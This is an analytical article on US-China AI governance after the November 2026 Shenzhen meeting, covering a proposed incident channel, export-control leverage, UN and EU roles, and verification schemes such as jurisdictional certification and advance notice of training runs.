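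Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Shortly beforehand, Trump told Asian and Pacific leaders that the United States opposed "any form of globalist regulation" and anything that would "control and stifle" AI, according to Daily Sabah's *Trump says US against 'globalist regulation' of AI in any form*. Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026) cites China's state news agency as reporting that Xi told Trump the two countries should work together to prevent security risks and keep AI under human control.

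Trump's rejection of global regulation doesn't rule out a deal with China alone, because such a deal would give no outside body power over the United States. A binding cap on AI training would be much harder to reconcile with what he has said, no matter who enforced it.

The next day Bessent said the leaders had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI, and he considered this one of the trip's main achievements, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). In the same interview he gave a narrower version, in which no "major military operation" should begin without a human. A drone that picks its own targets in a battle already under way would break the broad version but might not break the narrow one.

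| Commitment | Who has announced it | Is it operating? | Has anybody announced a way to verify it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| No AI control of nuclear weapons (November 2024) | Both governments | It is a promise that needs no institution | No |
| AI dialogue (May and September 2026) | Both governments | Officials and leaders have met; the talks produce no binding rules | There is nothing to verify yet |
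| Incident channel (September 2026) | Both governments | Not in mid-November | No |
| Humans involved in military decisions (November 2026) | Bessent; the Chinese account speaks more generally of human control | Unclear | No |
| "Joint guardrails" (November 2026) | Trump | No; KJZZ reported that nobody had announced their contents | No |

The incident channel is the most concrete of these. VOA (2026), the American public broadcaster, reported just before the Shenzhen meeting that the channel was not yet operating and that senior officials still mostly contacted one another directly. The two governments don't appear to have published a definition of an incident. The term might cover a stolen model, an AI that breaks into a computer system by itself, or a stock-market crash.

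If an American company's AI agent accidentally broke into a Chinese hospital's computers, the US government could warn China only after the company had noticed and reported the break-in and officials had judged it serious enough to pass on. Paul Triolo, a consultant quoted in VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*, says that both countries would need domestic reporting duties, an agreed threshold for notifying each other, and probably technical staff. The United States has no federal reporting duty so far. Lee and Hedlin list four Chinese agencies that share oversight of AI and mention others without naming them, so someone would have to decide which agency receives US warnings.

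A channel like this needs almost no verification, since each side wants the other to know that an accident was not an attack. Neither government would learn from it about a training run that the other wanted to hide.

The next chance for an announcement is the G20 summit near Miami on 14 and 15 December. AiF's *Трамп заявил, что Си Цзиньпин посетит саммит G20 в Майами* (2026), a Russian news report, quotes Trump as saying that Xi will attend. Mediafax's *Putin l-a refuzat pe Trump*, from Romania, lists new technologies among the main topics, along with energy security and cutting regulation. A launch date for the incident channel is a plausible result, but Kyle Chan, a China specialist at the Brookings Institution, told AFP before the Shenzhen meeting that an arms control treaty for AI was "very, very unlikely for the foreseeable future".

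### The EU, the UN and smaller states

The European Union accepts more shared regulation of AI than any other group of states. Its AI Act applies to foreign companies that offer their models in Europe, and its members can't opt out. But the act excludes AI used only for military, defence or national security purposes, and the Council of Europe's treaty also leaves out national defence. Even governments that agree on most of the rules have exempted their armed forces, which suggests that a treaty covering military data centres would be extremely hard to negotiate.

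UN bodies can study and discuss AI but can't inspect anyone. In 2025 the General Assembly created a scientific panel of 40 experts and an annual dialogue on AI governance, both limited to non-military AI. The panel could give smaller countries reliable information that doesn't come from the US government, the Chinese government or a company.

China says it supports rules under the UN. MIRI's *Promising Signals on AI Governance from China* (2026) quotes Vice Premier Ding Xuexiang, who said in 2025 that China was ready to discuss "robust rules" in that framework. President Xi Jinping has also proposed a World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization, perhaps based in Shanghai, that could set governance rules. The United States has rejected efforts to regulate AI in international bodies, according to Reuters' *China's Xi Uses APEC to Challenge US on AI, Trade* (2025).

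MIRI wants to halt the development of superintelligence, so it looks for encouraging statements. Ding's statement is mildly encouraging, but a government that calls for rules gives up far less than one that admits inspectors. China would also gain influence from an organisation in Shanghai. Some Chinese experts are themselves cautious. One quoted in the newsletter aisafetychina considers a sweeping framework with the United States "unrealistic" and prefers narrow steps, such as technical exchanges on testing and joint exercises for AI emergencies.

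Canada's prime minister, Mark Carney, said in Shenzhen that the lack of global governance posed an "enormous risk" and that it was "past time" to develop international frameworks. Other countries have concentrated on securing their supplies. VOA reports that in November the UK, Japan, South Korea, Australia, India, Singapore, Israel, Qatar and the United Arab Emirates joined the United States in a declaration on protecting AI supply chains, including against theft and smuggling. A Chinese spokeswoman responded that China opposed closed, exclusive groupings.

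Singapore and the United Arab Emirates have good reasons to want a place in any later talks. Like Malaysia and other states, they host advanced chips, and a treaty that covered only American and Chinese territory would encourage companies to train AI models elsewhere. Host states could offer access to their data centres in return for a vote. Poorer countries with few chips have less to offer.

### Leverage and distrust from export controls

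Export controls could help the United States obtain an agreement because China wants chips that it can't yet make in sufficient quantity or quality. The United States could offer more of these chips on condition that they stay in monitored data centres, and stop deliveries if China turned inspectors away. China would find this offer easier to believe than a promise of future cooperation, because it could count the chips as they arrived.

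For this to work, the United States must be willing to relax the controls if China complies, because a government that expects to face them however it behaves has no reason to change. Present US policy suggests that it is not willing. Bessent said in November that the H200 remained the most advanced Nvidia chip that China could buy, and that American laboratories needed to keep their lead. The Commerce Department had tightened the rules on chips and remote access three days before the Shenzhen meeting. China's Commerce Ministry threatened countermeasures that week, according to The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China’s best option to contain chip row*.

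The controls also make monitoring look suspicious. A chip that reports its location would help verify a treaty, but it would also help the United States enforce its export rules, and Chinese officials could reasonably wonder which purpose mattered more. On the American side, three US agencies in September accused Chinese companies of using distillation to copy abilities from American models on an industrial scale. China denied it and accused the United States of seeking a "monopoly of the AI industry", according to AP's *China Hits Back at US Claims of 'Malicious' AI Distillation* (2026).

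American leverage will shrink as China makes more of its own chips. Bessent said China had ordered few H200s because it was building up its domestic industry, though he thought that industry was probably many years behind. China has some leverage too, since it can restrict exports of minerals such as gallium and germanium. Keeping chip controls out of the September proposal was a sensible way to get a hotline, which can work even if each country expects the other to keep competing. A cap on training would immediately bring chip controls back into the negotiations.

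### Arrangements that ask for less

Two rival states can inspect each other without an international agency, as the United States and Russia did under New START. Each could rely on inspectors it had chosen and trained, and no third country had a vote. For AI, however, the same arrangement would put officials from a state's main rival into its most valuable data centres.

A central agency would send inspectors from many countries and could serve every party, including those too small to have their own inspectorate. But it would take years to build, and its members would have to accept findings they disliked. Argentina and Brazil, former nuclear rivals, combined mutual and central inspection in a joint agency they set up in 1991. The agency's inspectors from each country check sites in the other, and the IAEA also inspects both countries. If the United States and China set up a similar agency,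 they would have to begin with much less trust.

*International Governance of Civilian AI* (Trager, Harack and colleagues, 2023) suggests jurisdictional certification, which would let each state supervise its own companies. An International AI Organization (IAIO) would check whether the state's laws and regulator met a common minimum standard. It would certify the country as a whole, so a foreign inspector would not normally need to see a company's models. States that lacked the staff could ask the IAIO to monitor their companies for them.

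Members would enforce the rules through trade. They would refuse to import goods that contained AI from an uncertified country, or that relied on such AI in their supply chain. They could also refuse to sell that country AI chips. Sanctions often fail because each government hopes that others will bear the cost. To prevent this, the organisation could make enforcement a condition of certification, so a member that kept trading freely with an uncertified country would risk losing its own certificate.

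Aviation already works rather like this. The International Civil Aviation Organization, a UN agency, audits how well each country oversees its airlines, and the US aviation regulator can bar the airlines of a country that falls short. The system's main weakness is that national regulators can be too close to their most important companies. The American regulator had left much of the Boeing 737 MAX's safety certification to Boeing's own staff, and two crashes in 2018 and 2019 killed 346 people. The best safeguard is that foreign regulators can act on their own, as China and many others did when they grounded the plane before the United States did.

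Foreign regulators could ground the Boeing 737 MAX because the crashes were public, but a forbidden training run might leave no public sign. Certification therefore suits rules on tests and safety procedures better than a strict compute cap. Members would also struggle to trace AI through supply chains, since a factory might use a model only to write its software. Most countries seem very unlikely to stop buying American or Chinese AI, so the threat would work best against small countries, which would revive the complaint about unequal rights.

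Trager and colleagues leave out military AI because they expect arms control to be slow and don't want it to hold up rules for companies, which built most of the leading models. This is a reasonable way to start, but it leaves the same gap as any other military exemption.

| Arrangement | Who does the checking | What a state gives up | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Advance notice of large training runs | A joint technical office | Secrecy about when it trains | Nothing stops a dangerous run |
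| Two rivals checking each other | The rival's inspectors | Control over who enters some of its most sensitive sites | Other countries' chips fall outside it |
| Central agency | International staff | The final say on whether it has complied | Slow to build, and powerful states may obstruct it |
| Jurisdictional certification | Its own regulator, which an international body audits | Some freedom to write its own AI laws | The regulator may protect its own companies |

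Daley proposes advance notice as a weaker bargain than a cap, but one that would still reduce the risk of surprise. Both countries would have to declare their large training runs and let the joint office check the records. The main attraction is that neither would have to accept a limit on what it trains. But the office would still need authentic records from large clusters, so the fear of spying would remain.

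Governments can also choose how much of the checking to leave to people. In a paper the Safe AI Forum published on 24 November, five days after the Shenzhen meeting, Shih and colleagues treat oversight, proofs and infrastructure as complementary. Roughly, oversight relies on people such as auditors, proofs on mathematics, and infrastructure on equipment in or around the chips. A state's own regulator could do much of the oversight, which would fit certification. A rival government could check a good mathematical proof from its own capital. Infrastructure would require both governments to trust the same devices.

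The paper has authors from both China and the West, but it doesn't commit any government to anything. It also isn't fully independent support for certification, because Ó hÉigeartaigh and Villalobos worked on the 2023 proposal too.

Shih and colleagues also examine how to turn broad goals into concrete, checkable claims. The promises from Shenzhen need this because nobody can inspect a whole country to find out whether its AI is "under human control". Officials could, however, check a claim that a certain data centre ran only models from an agreed list during a certain week. Both governments could try this check at one civilian site each before accepting any limit.
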